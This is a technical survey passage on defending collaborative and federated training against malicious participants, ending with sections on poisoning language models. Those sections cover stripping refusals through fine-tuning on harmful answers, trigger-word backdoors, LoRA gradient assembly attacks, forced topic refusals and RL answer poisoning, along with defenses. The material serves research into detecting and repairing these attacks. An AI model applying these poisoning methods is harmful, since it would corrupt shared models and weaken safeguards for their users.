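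Secure hardware, such as the trusted execution environments in Google's 2024 design by Eichner and colleagues, can also hide updates from the operator. If phones send encrypted updates that only an approved program on this hardware can open, the program could in principle run Krum, FLTrust or FLAME with little more computation than usual and release only the result. But users then have to trust the chip's maker and whoever has checked the program.

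Gascón and Raykova's zero-trust method adds secure aggregation to protect updates if the hardware fails, but that protection would not extend to a program that reads each update individually to run Krum.

| Design | What privacy depends on | Possible checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | cryptography and enough honest clients | size limits | 24 to 37 times the traffic of secure aggregation |
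| ACORN | cryptography and enough honest clients | size limits | proofs that take a minute or more for large updates |
| BREA | a limited number of clients pooling shares | Multi-Krum | comparing every pair, and revealing the distances |
| EIFFeL | fewer than a third of clients malicious | any test of a single update | traffic that grows with n²·d |
| Two or more servers | operators that don't share data | Multi-Krum and other comparisons | a second independent operator |
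| Secure hardware | the chip and the program it runs | any rule | special processors and outside review |

### Privacy noise against robust rules

Noise stopped the sentence-recovery attack, but it also makes malicious updates harder to recognize. Suppose each client clips its gradient to a length M and adds noise of standard deviation s to each of the d parameters before sending it. Krum's condition on the true gradient g then becomes

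C² · (V + d·s²) < ‖g‖²

where V is the variance from sampling examples and C is the constant for the aggregation rule. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* proves that no rule can meet this condition throughout training, because the privacy noise stays the same as the gradient shrinks.

A weaker guarantee is possible if the condition only has to hold while the gradient is longer than some threshold r. Training then reaches a model whose gradient is about that short. For a privacy level ε, the threshold has to satisfy at least

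r² ≥ 4·C²·M²·d·ln(1.25b/(N·a)) / (b·N·(e^ε − 1))

where b is the number of examples per gradient, N is the size of the dataset and a is the small allowance in the definition of differential privacy. A model with 100 times as many parameters therefore has a minimum threshold ten times as high, while larger batches lower it.

The paper's experiments included a digit classifier with 79,510 parameters and gradients clipped to a maximum length of 2. With batches of 50 and ε = 0.2 per round, the paper's noise formula gives a standard deviation of only about 0.044 per parameter, but the noise over all the parameters has a length of about 12, six times the maximum gradient length. With batches of 1,000, the noise length falls to about 1.7.

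Tests on clothing images showed a similar effect. With noise but no attackers, accuracy was close to 80 percent for most batch sizes. With three of 15 clients using the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, clients needed batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy that batches of about 50 gave without an attack. A phone with 50 examples cannot use batches that large. When six clients were malicious and the privacy setting was stricter, accuracy stayed well below 60 percent even with batches of 1,500. However, some models reached reasonable accuracy without meeting the condition.

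Noise added for privacy also weakens a proof that an update's length is within a limit. If honest updates include noise of length 12, the server has to set the limit above 12, and a malicious client can use all of that length for its attack. Secure aggregation can reduce this problem because the server sees only the sum. The variances of independent noise add up, so if 100 clients each add a tenth as much noise, the sum has as much as one client would otherwise have added alone. Each update then has noise of length 1.2, and the server can set a much lower limit. Malicious clients can leave out their share of the noise, so honest clients have to add slightly more to maintain the same privacy.

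## Training without a trusted server or a common clock

In the systems described so far, one server receives every update, and the honest clients in a round all start from the same model. In other systems there is no server, and the participants, called peers, send models directly to one another. They do this because they don't trust a common operator or because they can reach only nearby devices, as with sensors in a field. A malicious peer can send each neighbor a different model, and no honest peer sees enough of the traffic to notice. The peers also have to agree among themselves, as in the Byzantine generals problem.

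If all peers can reach each other, broadcast protocols can ensure that they all receive the same messages. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) studies the harder case in which many pairs of peers have no direct link and peers have no identities that the whole network can check.

### Clipping each neighbor's model

Without attackers, peers can use gossip averaging. Each peer repeatedly replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbors' models, and over many rounds all the models approach the overall average. ClippedGossip limits how far any one neighbor can pull:

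new w_i = w_i + Σ_j a_ij · min(1, τ_i/‖w_j − w_i‖) · (w_j − w_i)

Here w_i is peer i's model, a_ij is the weight it gives to neighbor j, and τ_i is its clipping limit. This is centered clipping with each peer's own model as the center.

Suppose a peer's one-parameter model is at 0.50, and it gives itself and three neighbors a weight of 1/4 each. Two honest neighbors send 0.52 and 0.46, and a malicious one sends 5. Plain gossip moves the peer to 1.62. If the peer instead limits how far each neighbor's model can differ from its own to 0.05, the malicious model counts as 0.55 and the peer moves to 0.5075. This is close to the 0.495 it would reach if the malicious neighbor had sent 0.50, the peer's own value.

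The guarantee depends on two numbers. The first, δ, is the largest total weight that any honest peer gives to malicious neighbors. It can differ greatly from the fraction of peers that are malicious, because one attacker linked to everyone can do more harm than many attackers with few links to honest peers. The second is the spectral gap γ, which measures how well the honest peers are connected. One round of plain gossip among them multiplies their disagreement by at most 1 − γ. The gap is 1 if every honest peer is linked to every other, and 0 if the honest network is split into separate parts.

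With a suitable clipping limit, one round of ClippedGossip multiplies the disagreement by at most 1 − γ + c√δ, where c is a constant. If c√δ is larger than γ, the theorem no longer guarantees that the peers move closer together. For training on heterogeneous data, He and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient falls to the order of

δζ²/γ²

as long as δ is at most of the order of γ². As before, ζ² limits how much the honest peers' gradients differ. In a fully connected network γ is 1, and the bound has the same order as the one for training with a server. With γ = 0.1, it is 100 times as large.

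### When a few links decide the outcome

When peers are poorly connected, the problem can be unsolvable for any algorithm. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 50 peers. Every peer is linked to all the others in its group, and a single link joins the groups. One malicious peer has a link to each group. The peers must compute the average of their numbers, and every peer in A holds 0.

If everyone in B also holds 0, the true average is 0, but the attacker can imitate a third group whose members all hold 1. If everyone in B holds 1, the true average is 0.5, and the attacker can imitate a group that holds 0. In both cases, A appears to be connected to one group with 0 and another with 1, and it can't determine which is real. A's answer will therefore be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases, even though the attacker has only 2 of the network's 2,453 links.

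Robust rules can fail without any attacker when two groups of peers are joined by a single link. In one test, He and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 to one group and 5 to 9 to the other. The geometric median and the trimmed mean reached only about 50 percent accuracy, because the peer at each end of the link received one model from the other group and many from its own, and the rules discarded the one that differed. ClippedGossip did as well as plain gossip. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, where both groups had the same kind of data, the average model within each group was over 80 percent accurate with either the geometric median or the trimmed mean, but the average across both groups was below 30 percent accurate because the groups had settled on incompatible models.

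A second link between the groups raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. Plain gossip then needs at most about 24 rounds to halve the disagreement, down from 45, and the error bound shrinks by a factor of about 3.4. ClippedGossip learned faster, but the other rules stayed at 50 percent until the researchers also added bucketing. He and colleagues recommend adding random links to any poorly connected network.

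An attacker can keep the groups apart despite clipping by sending models that look ordinary. In the dissensus attack, as He and colleagues call it, the malicious peer sends each neighbor a model that offsets the pull of that neighbor's honest neighbors. In the example above, the honest neighbors pull the peer down by a total of 0.02 before weighting, so the attacker sends 0.52 and the peer stays at 0.50. Clipping doesn't change this message because it differs from the peer's model by less than the limit of 0.05. In tests, accuracy fell sharply as attackers gained more weight.

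The clipping limit is also hard to choose. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects that the limit in the ClippedGossip proof requires information that peers don't have, and that results are very sensitive to the limit. Earlier, He and colleagues proposed a practical substitute based on the distances to a peer's closest neighbors, and found that small changes to the limit made little difference. But their substitute is slightly smaller than the theory requires, so the proof doesn't cover it exactly.

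### Late updates that look like attacks

Even with a server, clients may not train in sync. In asynchronous training, the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives instead of waiting for a full round, so slow clients don't hold up fast ones. But the server then has no group of updates to compare, and an honest client's gradient may have been computed on a model that the server has long since replaced.

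*Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) introduced Kardam, a filter for asynchronous training that checks how fast gradients change. The server takes the difference between a new gradient and the last one it used, and divides the length of that difference by the distance the model moved in between. It accepts the new gradient if this ratio is no higher than a threshold, which is based on ratios computed from each client's own successive gradients. With ten clients, of which up to three may be malicious (f = 3), the threshold is the value that separates the seven smallest ratios from the three largest.

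Suppose the loss is w², so the gradient is 2w, and the last step moved the model from 0.50 to 0.48:

| New gradient | Value | Change from the last gradient, 1.00 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and on time | 0.96 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Honest but computed at w = 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 30 |
| Malicious, −10 times the true gradient | −9.60 | 10.60 | 530 |

Each client's own ratio is 2 here, so the filter rejects the late gradient along with the malicious one. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter will reject some clients that are unusually fast or slow.

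A second filter limits how often the same clients can contribute. Damaskinos and colleagues proved that if delays are unlimited and the server accepts any number of gradients in a row from one client, a single attacker can defeat any method by responding faster than everyone else. Kardam therefore rejects a gradient if accepting it would let any f clients supply more than f of the last 2f + 1 gradients, so at least f + 1 of them come from honest clients even if f clients are malicious. The method tolerates attackers only up to about a third of clients. It also gives late gradients less weight. In one version, a gradient ten updates late gets about 14 percent of its normal weight.

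In the original test, three of ten clients sent −10 times their gradient, and Kardam rejected every malicious gradient. In *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), Kardam again rejected every malicious gradient, but it also rejected nearly 99 percent of the honest ones and learned more slowly than a server training alone on a small dataset. Kardam's theory implies that when three of ten clients are malicious, at least 57 percent of updates should be honest ones that pass the first filter. The *Zeno++* test broke Kardam's assumptions because it used four or eight attackers out of ten and didn't limit how many gradients they could send in a row. But *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) reports that even with only three attackers, Kardam rejected about the same share of honest gradients as malicious ones.

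Zeno++ avoids comparing clients. As in FLTrust, the server computes a gradient v on its own data and rescales each client's gradient g to the same length. It then accepts g if

α·(v · g) − ρ·‖g‖² ≥ −α·ε

where α is the learning rate. The first term estimates how much the step would reduce the loss on the server's data, ρ penalizes large steps, and ε allows some error. With the settings in the paper and gradients of length 1, the server accepts any gradient whose cosine similarity to v is at least −0.08. The server can refresh v after every ten updates, which keeps its own workload small. It doesn't need to know who sent a gradient or to assume that most clients are honest.

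To test Zeno++, Xie and colleagues reserved 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for the server. When four of ten clients sent −10 times their gradients, training was only slightly slower than without an attack. With eight attackers, Zeno++ still made progress, while Kardam and the undefended method failed. Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest gradients, but learned far more than a server training on its 2,500 images alone. They tested only reversed gradients and flipped labels. An attacker whose updates stayed just within the acceptance limit would be harder to stop, especially since Zeno++ doesn't restrict how often one client can send.

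### Open training with random audits

Volunteers lend their computers to scientific projects such as Folding@home, and several research groups want to train large language models over the internet the same way. Anyone could join, including attackers. But the training data are usually public, so one participant can check another's work by repeating the calculation.

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, use this for random audits. Every peer has the whole model and access to all the training data. A public random number determines which examples each peer uses in a step, so there is only one correct gradient for it to report. A step works as follows:

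1. Each peer computes its gradient, cuts it into n parts and publishes a short fingerprint of each part, so that it can't change them later.
2. Peer 1 collects everyone's first part, peer 2 everyone's second part, and so on. Each combines its parts by centered clipping and sends back the result.
3. The peers jointly generate a random number that nobody can predict or control. It selects one or more peers as validators and a peer for each validator to check.
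4. The validators recompute those gradients and report any that don't match the fingerprints.

If a validator accuses a peer of sending a wrong gradient, all the other peers recalculate it. They ban the accused if the gradient was wrong and the accuser if it was right. Since each peer combines only one part of the gradient, it sends and receives about as much data as in ordinary distributed training, plus some small messages.

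A peer could also lie about the part it combined. If it applied centered clipping correctly, the clipped differences between the inputs and the result add up to zero. To check this, each peer publishes one number, the component of its own clipped difference along a random direction, and everyone checks that these numbers add up to zero.

Some misconduct is harder to prove, such as failing to send data to one particular peer. In such cases, any peer can have another removed, but only by leaving as well. If seven of 16 peers are malicious and one of them uses this rule to remove an honest peer, the malicious share falls from 43.8 percent to 42.9 percent (six of 14).

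Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method on 16 peers, seven of them malicious, training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. With one validator per step and all seven attacking, the chance that an honest validator checks a malicious peer is about one in four at first. The peers usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping, one validator was enough for the model to recover from every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*, which required two. Two validators use an eighth of the group's computing power. Most of the attacks defeated the other defenses in the comparison, even though those defenses had a trusted server. The method also protected the training of a language model, ALBERT-large, on 16 machines, but the researchers left out the two attacks that need the most coordination.

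Audits work best against repeated attacks. In this setting, a peer that cheats in a single step has about a 96 percent chance of escaping that step's audit, so the group relies on clipping to limit the damage. Comparing fingerprints requires different machines to produce exactly the same result from the same calculation, which graphics processors don't always do.

A banned attacker could return under a new name. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest that newcomers compute correct gradients for many consecutive steps before the group uses any of their work. An attacker with 100 false names would then need the computing power of 100 peers. They describe this rule as a heuristic.

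### Corrupted signals between layers

Gorbunov's method requires every peer to hold the whole model, and the largest language models don't fit on a volunteer's computer. Pipeline training splits the model instead. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works across volunteers' machines. Each machine, or worker, holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. It receives the previous stage's outputs, called activations, for a batch of text, runs its own layers and passes the result on. After the last stage computes the error, gradients travel back through the same stages. Several workers hold copies of each stage and process different batches. The system can replace workers that crash or leave, but it doesn't address workers that deliberately send false results.

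A malicious worker can corrupt the activations or the gradients it passes on. Krum and the median can't repair these signals, because each worker's output belongs to a different batch. Replacing one worker's output with the median of the others would feed the next stage a mixture of unrelated texts. An honest worker that receives corrupted activations will also produce strange results.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Sentinel*, place trusted verifiers between the stages. A verifier keeps a running average of the activations from each stage:

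m(t) = β·m(t − 1) + (1 − β)·(average activations at step t)

The verifier also keeps a running average for gradients. It compares each worker's signal with the running average by average absolute difference, by distance after standardizing the values, by the share of values with the opposite sign, and by how the values are distributed along random directions. A worker fails if any of these results differs from the recent median by more than a certain multiple of the usual spread. The verifier adjusts this multiple to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1 percent.

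The verifier bans a worker after five failures, but 100 clean steps in a row cancel one failure. It bans a worker immediately for an extreme deviation. When a verifier detects corrupted activations, it warns the later verifiers so that they don't blame honest workers for the same batch. During the backward pass, the affected workers receive the running average of past gradients instead of the real ones, so training can continue.

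The main tests used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, split into 16 stages with eight workers each. Two workers in every stage, or 25 percent, were malicious, but only a quarter of them attacked at the same time. The table gives the loss on held-out text after 5,000 steps, where lower is better:

| Attack | Loss, no checks | Loss with Sentinel | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
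| Activations set to zero | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Gradients replaced by random numbers | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients replaced by subtle noise (90% setting) | 4.22 | 3.97 | 75% |
| Gradients reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| 1 percent of gradient signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

Sentinel missed every attacker who reversed gradients or flipped some of their signs. Gradients from single batches vary widely around a small average, which probably explains why reversed ones didn't stand out. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks Sentinel misses do little harm, and proved under simplified conditions that the final error is proportional to the detection threshold. The harm is still measurable, since at a loss of 3.99 the model assigns the correct next token about 16 percent less probability, on a geometric average, than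 at a loss of 3.82.

In a harder test, three of the eight workers in each stage attacked at the same time with a random mix of methods. Sentinel caught 87 to 92 percent of the attackers on three datasets, and the loss stayed within about 0.01 of the loss without an attack. Between 8 and 18 percent of the workers it flagged were honest. With a 4-billion-parameter model and 176 workers, Sentinel caught 69 percent of attackers, and the loss was 3.71, versus 3.67 without an attack.

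Dolatabadi and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which malicious workers keep their own running average and drift toward a chosen target. Sentinel caught all of these workers. But the attack was far from subtle, since it raised the loss to about 7.8 without Sentinel. A better test would use an attacker who maximizes the damage while staying below all four thresholds.

The paper defends the 25 and 37.5 percent shares by citing eight earlier studies that used between 19 and 47 percent. It also describes them as a worst case meant to deter attackers, and reports nearly perfect detection at lower shares. The shares used in earlier studies are weak evidence about real attackers, but such shares are much easier to reach here than on phones. A quarter of 128 workers is 32 machines, which an attacker could rent for about $39 an hour at the $1.21 an hour that Dolatabadi and colleagues quote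 for a suitable cloud machine.

How the attackers are spread across stages matters more. Sentinel assumes an honest majority in every stage, and the tests ensured this by making exactly two or three of the eight workers in a stage malicious. If 32 malicious workers were assigned at random to 16 stages of eight workers each, the chance that they made up at least half of some stage would be above 80 percent. The paper's formula for how many attackers random assignment can tolerate gives no guarantee at ordinary confidence levels with so few workers per stage, though adding workers to each stage would help.

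Sentinel also still requires trust. The organizer runs the verifiers, which cost about 15 cents an hour each, and Sentinel assumes that honest workers run the first and last stages. Only honest workers may participate in the first 1,000 steps, while the verifiers establish a baseline for normal signals. An earlier proposal by Lin Lu and colleagues had a second worker repeat every calculation, which catches every attack but halves the training speed. Sentinel checks only the signals between stages, so workers that hold copies of the same stage still need a rule such as Krum when they combine their parameter updates. It is also designed to prevent disruption, not to detect backdoors.

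### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

After their initial training, language models often improve through reinforcement learning, in which they answer questions and learn from the answers that earn a reward. Peers can share this work by exchanging only the text of their answers, which takes far less bandwidth than exchanging gradients. Each peer scores all the answers and updates its own model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, November 2025) showed that a malicious peer can poison the other models through these answers alone.

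They studied GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several answers to the same question. An answer with reward r gets the score

(r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation

If three of 12 answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer scores about 1.73. The method applies this score to every token in the answer, so the model also learns anything unwanted that a correct answer contains. The reward usually depends only on the format and the final result, so it doesn't penalize the unwanted part.

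When one of four peers was malicious, its attacks quickly affected small models of 1.5 billion parameters. An irrelevant phrase spread to almost all of the answers from the honest peers' models within about 40 rounds of training. A false piece of arithmetic appeared in about 90 percent of the relevant cases, and an unwanted software library appeared in more than half of the programs. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of the answers from the honest peers' models, which would make the finished model more expensive to run.

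The attacker's share mattered less when peers chose their own questions, because a malicious peer then supplied every answer in some groups. When all peers answered the same questions, the phrase attack failed if the attacker's share was very low.

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defenses. If all peers have the same model, each can check whether every token in an answer was among the 50 its own model ranked most likely at that point. This check stopped the phrase and the library, but not the false arithmetic, since a wrong digit can still be fairly likely. In the other defense, a separate language model judges each answer and cancels the reward for any it flags as malicious. This also stopped the phrase and the library, but the false arithmetic spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it.

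Neither defense stopped the attack on length. The attacker had selected long, correct answers from the output of the model being trained, so they looked like honest answers. A length limit suited to the task would reduce the damage, but might also cut off honest answers to difficult questions.

A judge with 14 billion parameters missed 1.5 percent of the answers with false arithmetic and 3.8 percent of those with the phrase, but it rejected about a quarter of good honest solutions. A judge with 32 billion parameters rejected only 4 percent of the honest solutions but missed 37 percent of the answers with the phrase, often because it checked the mathematics and ignored the irrelevant text. Blagoev and colleagues didn't test answers written to deceive the judge, and expect that some could succeed.

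## Malicious clients in the fine-tuning of language models

Clients can also fine-tune a language model together through a central server, and a malicious client can try to change which questions the model will answer. In federated instruction tuning, the clients train a shared assistant on their own pairs of instructions and responses, such as customers' questions and good answers.

Sending billions of parameters in every round would be slow, so most systems use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a client trains a matrix B with 4,096 rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and 4,096 columns. The layer then uses

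W + B·A

With r = 32, A and B together have 262,144 entries, while W has 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Clients send their A and B for every adapted layer instead of a full update, and the server averages these matrices.

### Training on harmful answers

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) began the research on clients who weaken a model's refusals. In its experiments, honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, two datasets of people's conversations with chatbots. Malicious clients trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. These pairs came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset that labels unsafe answers, or were written by another language model.

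The shared model was the base version of Llama2-7B, which has no safety training of its own and had to learn refusals from the clients. Three of the ten clients were malicious. Each client had 500 examples, and training ran for 100 rounds with three randomly chosen clients in each. Ye and colleagues then gave the finished model harmful requests and measured the share of safe responses in two ways. The first number in each cell comes from searching for refusal phrases, the second from a language model that judged the responses:

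| Honest data | Harmful data | No attack | Attack, averaging | Attack, Krum | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 83%, 66% | 50%, 26% | 55%, 28% | 77%, 84% |
| LMSYS-Chat | generated | 83%, 66% | 43%, 11% | 50%, 17% | 78%, 83% |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 79%, 43% | 39%, 12% | 40%, 9% | 82%, 82% |
| WildChat | generated | 79%, 43% | 31%, 6% | 39%, 8% | 77%, 73% |

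Both measures fell sharply in every test, though the size of the damage is uncertain because the two disagree even without an attack. The model's helpfulness score barely changed, so the attack would be hard to notice in ordinary use.

Ye and colleagues classify this attack as data poisoning. Six existing defenses, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, did little against it. The abstract reports a benefit of at most 4 percent, while the tables show gains of up to 15 points when measured by refusal phrases and 5 when scored by the judge. These gains are still far smaller than the losses the attack caused.

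Ye and colleagues' explanation is that honest and malicious clients both train the model to answer requests directly and in detail, and differ only in the kind of request. When the researchers compared the directions of ten clients' updates, the malicious updates did not form a group, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

The small number of clients per round probably contributed too. If three of ten clients are malicious and the server picks three at random, at least two of those picked will be malicious in about 18 percent of rounds, and no robust rule can handle a malicious majority. With only three updates, Krum's guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker.

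### Repairing the model after training

Since the server could not identify the malicious clients, Ye and colleagues had it repair the finished model. The server fine-tunes the combined LoRA matrices for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and others pair ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't start refusing everything.

The server can take the examples from an existing dataset, have another language model write them, or have the damaged model write them. In the last two cases, the server asks the model to write harmful and ordinary requests, then asks it to respond to them, adding a safety reminder to the harmful ones. The table shows the results for examples written by another language model, which worked best. By the judge's measure, the repaired model was safer than one trained without any attack. When the damaged model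 wrote the examples, the judge's score was between 58 and 73 percent, and helpfulness fell in most tests.

The repair doesn't depend on the aggregation rule. In one comparison of seven rules, it raised the judge's score to between 82 and 88 percent after each one. Ye and colleagues did not test it against attackers who prepare for it. It should work best against a general loss of refusals, because the server's operator knows what kind of behavior to restore. A backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase would be harder to repair, as backdoors on rare images are.

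Later work showed that an attacker may not need to control any clients. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, considered an attacker who publishes poisoned text online, where honest clients collect it for training. When a tenth of ten clients' combined training data was poisoned, the backdoor worked on 93 to 99.5 percent of inputs containing the trigger in two 7-billion-parameter models. The trigger could be as ordinary as the word "Firstly". Poisoning only 2 percent of the data still gave a success rate above 70 percent.

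Krum kept this backdoor's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. So did FreqFed, a defense that compares the low-frequency components of updates and keeps the largest group of similar updates. Both failed once most clients had poisoned data, because the poisoned updates were then the typical ones. *ProtegoFed* (2026) approaches this problem through the clients' data instead of their updates.

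### Averaging A and B separately

LoRA also creates a weakness. It changes the model by the product B·A, but many systems average the B matrices and the A matrices separately. Suppose each matrix is a single number. One client sends B = 1 and A = 1, and another sends B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so the average product is 1. But the averages of B and A are both 0, so the server applies a change of 0.

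In general, the average product differs from the product of the averages by

(1/n) · Σ_i (B_i − B_avg)·(A_i − A_avg)

where B_avg and A_avg are the averages over the n clients. The error is small if the clients' matrices stay close together, which starting every round from the same A and B encourages. It disappears if all clients use the same fixed A and train only B. Other schemes, which *Rethinking Factor Sharing in Federated LoRA* (2026) compares, have clients share one matrix and keep their own version of the other, so each client ends up with a different model.

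A server that checks B and A separately can miss a malicious update. Suppose some honest clients send B = 1 and A = −1, while others send B = −1 and A = 1, so that every honest product is −1. A malicious client sends B = 1 and A = 1. Both values also appear in honest updates, but their product is 1 instead of −1.

### Gradient Assembly Poisoning

*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called Gradient Assembly Poisoning that exploits this blind spot. Each malicious client keeps its A and B matrices within their normal ranges, but the matrices' combined effect gradually moves the model toward behavior the attacker has chosen. The malicious clients don't need to communicate or see other clients' data.

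Dong and colleagues tested it on three LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, on ChatGLM-6B and on the much smaller GPT-2. Two of ten clients were malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The table gives the share of responses with explicitly malicious content, and the perplexity of the responses, where a higher number means less natural text:

| Model | Malicious content, no attack | With attack | Perplexity, no attack | With attack |
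|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.4% | 6.6% | 14.9 | 30.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.4% | 3.7% | 21.6 | 33.7 |
| LLaMA-33B | 3.1% | 5.1% | 18.0 | 38.0 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.3% | 5.6% | 21.3 | 70.1 |
| GPT-2 | 0% | 0.7% | 5.9 | 5.2 |

The attack clearly had an effect, but a smaller one than the abstract suggests. The abstract's increase of "over 800%" in errors is a rise from 0.81 to 7.56 percent on one group of topics in one model. The abstract also reports a drop of up to 14.5 percent in BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference answers. In the text, LLaMA-13B's BLEU score falls from 0.83 to 0.71, which matches that drop, but in the results table it rises from 0.77 to 0.83.

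There is stronger evidence that the attack is hard to detect, though it covers only three detectors. A limit on the length of each matrix caught none of the malicious updates. FoolsGold, which flags clients that resemble each other, caught 1.2 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2.1 percent of honest updates. Spectral Signatures, which checks for an unusual shared direction, caught none and wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of honest updates.

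### Checking the product

The obvious defense is to check B·A as well. Dong and colleagues propose this, along with stricter checks on the layers where an attack does most harm, but they tested neither. They warn that computing the product would give up some of LoRA's savings. The cost need not be high, because a server can compare two clients' products without writing either of them out:

⟨B_1A_1, B_2A_2⟩ = trace( (B_1ᵀB_2) · (A_2A_1ᵀ) )

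Both matrices in parentheses are r × r. These inner products give the length of each client's product and the distance between any two products, and Krum needs no other information.

Checking each product is not enough, however, if the server still averages A and B separately. In the example with (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both products are exactly 1 and would pass any check, yet the two clients cancel each other. To prevent this, the server would have to average the products too. That average can have a rank of up to n·r, or 320 for ten clients with r = 32, which is too high for the original small matrices. An attacker who knows about the check can also keep the product within the spread of honest ones, as earlier attacks do with ordinary updates.

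### Teaching a model to refuse chosen topics

A malicious client can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained models to refuse those about a chosen topic or from a chosen group and answer others as usual. Their targets were the US Democratic Party, men, gamers and lawyers. In tests without federated learning, poisoning 1 percent of the training data made a medical chatbot refuse 23 percent of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian.

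The federated tests used Llama2-7B and ten clients, each with 500 examples, for 30 rounds. Honest clients' data included 3 percent safety examples. Malicious clients trained on refusals to answer questions on the target topic, and in a stronger version of the attack they also changed the training loss to give those refusals more weight. When 10 percent of clients were malicious, the model refused 58.75 percent of questions on the target topics with poisoned data alone and 66.25 percent with the altered loss. It refused fewer than 10 percent of other questions.

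Al Mamun and colleagues report results for malicious shares from 1 to 20 percent, but one client in ten is already 10 percent, and they don't explain how they tested 1 percent. With two malicious clients out of ten, they tried four defenses in an attack on questions about the Democratic Party:

| Defense | Refused on topic, poisoned data | Refused on topic, altered loss | Refused on other topics |
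|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98% | 13%, 2% |
| Multi-Krum | 92% | 96% | 11%, 2% |
| FreqFed | 94% | 97% | 10%, 3% |
| MESAS (statistical tests) | 93% | 96% | 8.5%, 5% |
| AlignIns (direction of updates) | 91% | 94% | 7%, 4% |

The last column gives the figure for poisoned data first. All ten clients took part in every round and the number of attackers stayed within Krum's limit, so having too few clients per round doesn't explain this failure.

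Al Mamun and colleagues argue that refusals are easy to teach because a model with safety training already knows how to refuse. If it refuses a question with probability p and the attacker wants probability q, the smallest necessary change in its distribution of answers, measured by KL divergence, is

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Raising refusals from 1 percent to 90 percent requires a change of about 3.8. If the attacker instead wants a new answer with an initial probability of one in a million, the change is at least 12.1. The formula measures changes in answers, not parameters, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it. The updates also support it, because the malicious ones were closer to the previous global model than the honest ones were. A filter that looks for large changes would therefore have no basis for rejecting them.

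The repair that Ye and colleagues propose could make this attack worse if its examples taught the model to refuse even more often. Ordinary fine-tuning helped somewhat in a test without federated learning, but after 150 passes through 1,000 examples about cricket, the model still refused 26 percent of questions about the Democratic Party.

### Classifying LoRA updates

Safe-FedLLM, a defense against clients who train on harmful answers, looks for the marks that such training leaves in B. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, train a simple classifier before federated training begins, using labeled updates from simulated honest and malicious clients. It takes the change in the B matrices of the model's first layer, scales it to length 1 to get a vector x, and computes the probability that the client is malicious:

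s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·x + c)))

where a and c are learned from the labeled updates. The server gives suspicious clients less weight in the average, and skips a round if nearly all the selected clients look malicious.

One version classifies every local training step and another classifies the client's final update. Both become less accurate as the global model changes, so the server fixes each client's weight after 20 rounds. The third version has each client train a second pair of LoRA matrices used only for detection. This pair doesn't follow the global model, so the classifier stays accurate.

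In the main tests, three of ten clients were malicious and three clients took part in each round. These are the shares of safe responses with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, by refusal phrases and then by the judge:

| Rule | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 91%, 76% | 98%, 96% |
| Averaging | 52%, 15% | 61%, 44% |
| Trimmed mean | 52%, 11% | 60%, 43% |
| Multi-Krum | 60%, 21% | 73%, 59% |
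| FLAME | 53%, 18% | 78%, 61% |
| DnC | 60%, 17% | 81%, 67% |
| Safe-FedLLM, every step | 89%, 76% | 70%, 58% |
| Safe-FedLLM, second pair | 92%, 77% | 98%, 97% |

The version with a second pair of matrices restored safety almost completely, and on these datasets it did so even when half the clients were malicious. It added only five minutes to a training run of two and a half hours, but doubled the memory required. The Qwen results also show that older defenses can help against harmful answers, since DnC and FLAME recovered a good part of the lost safety and beat the version that classifies every step.

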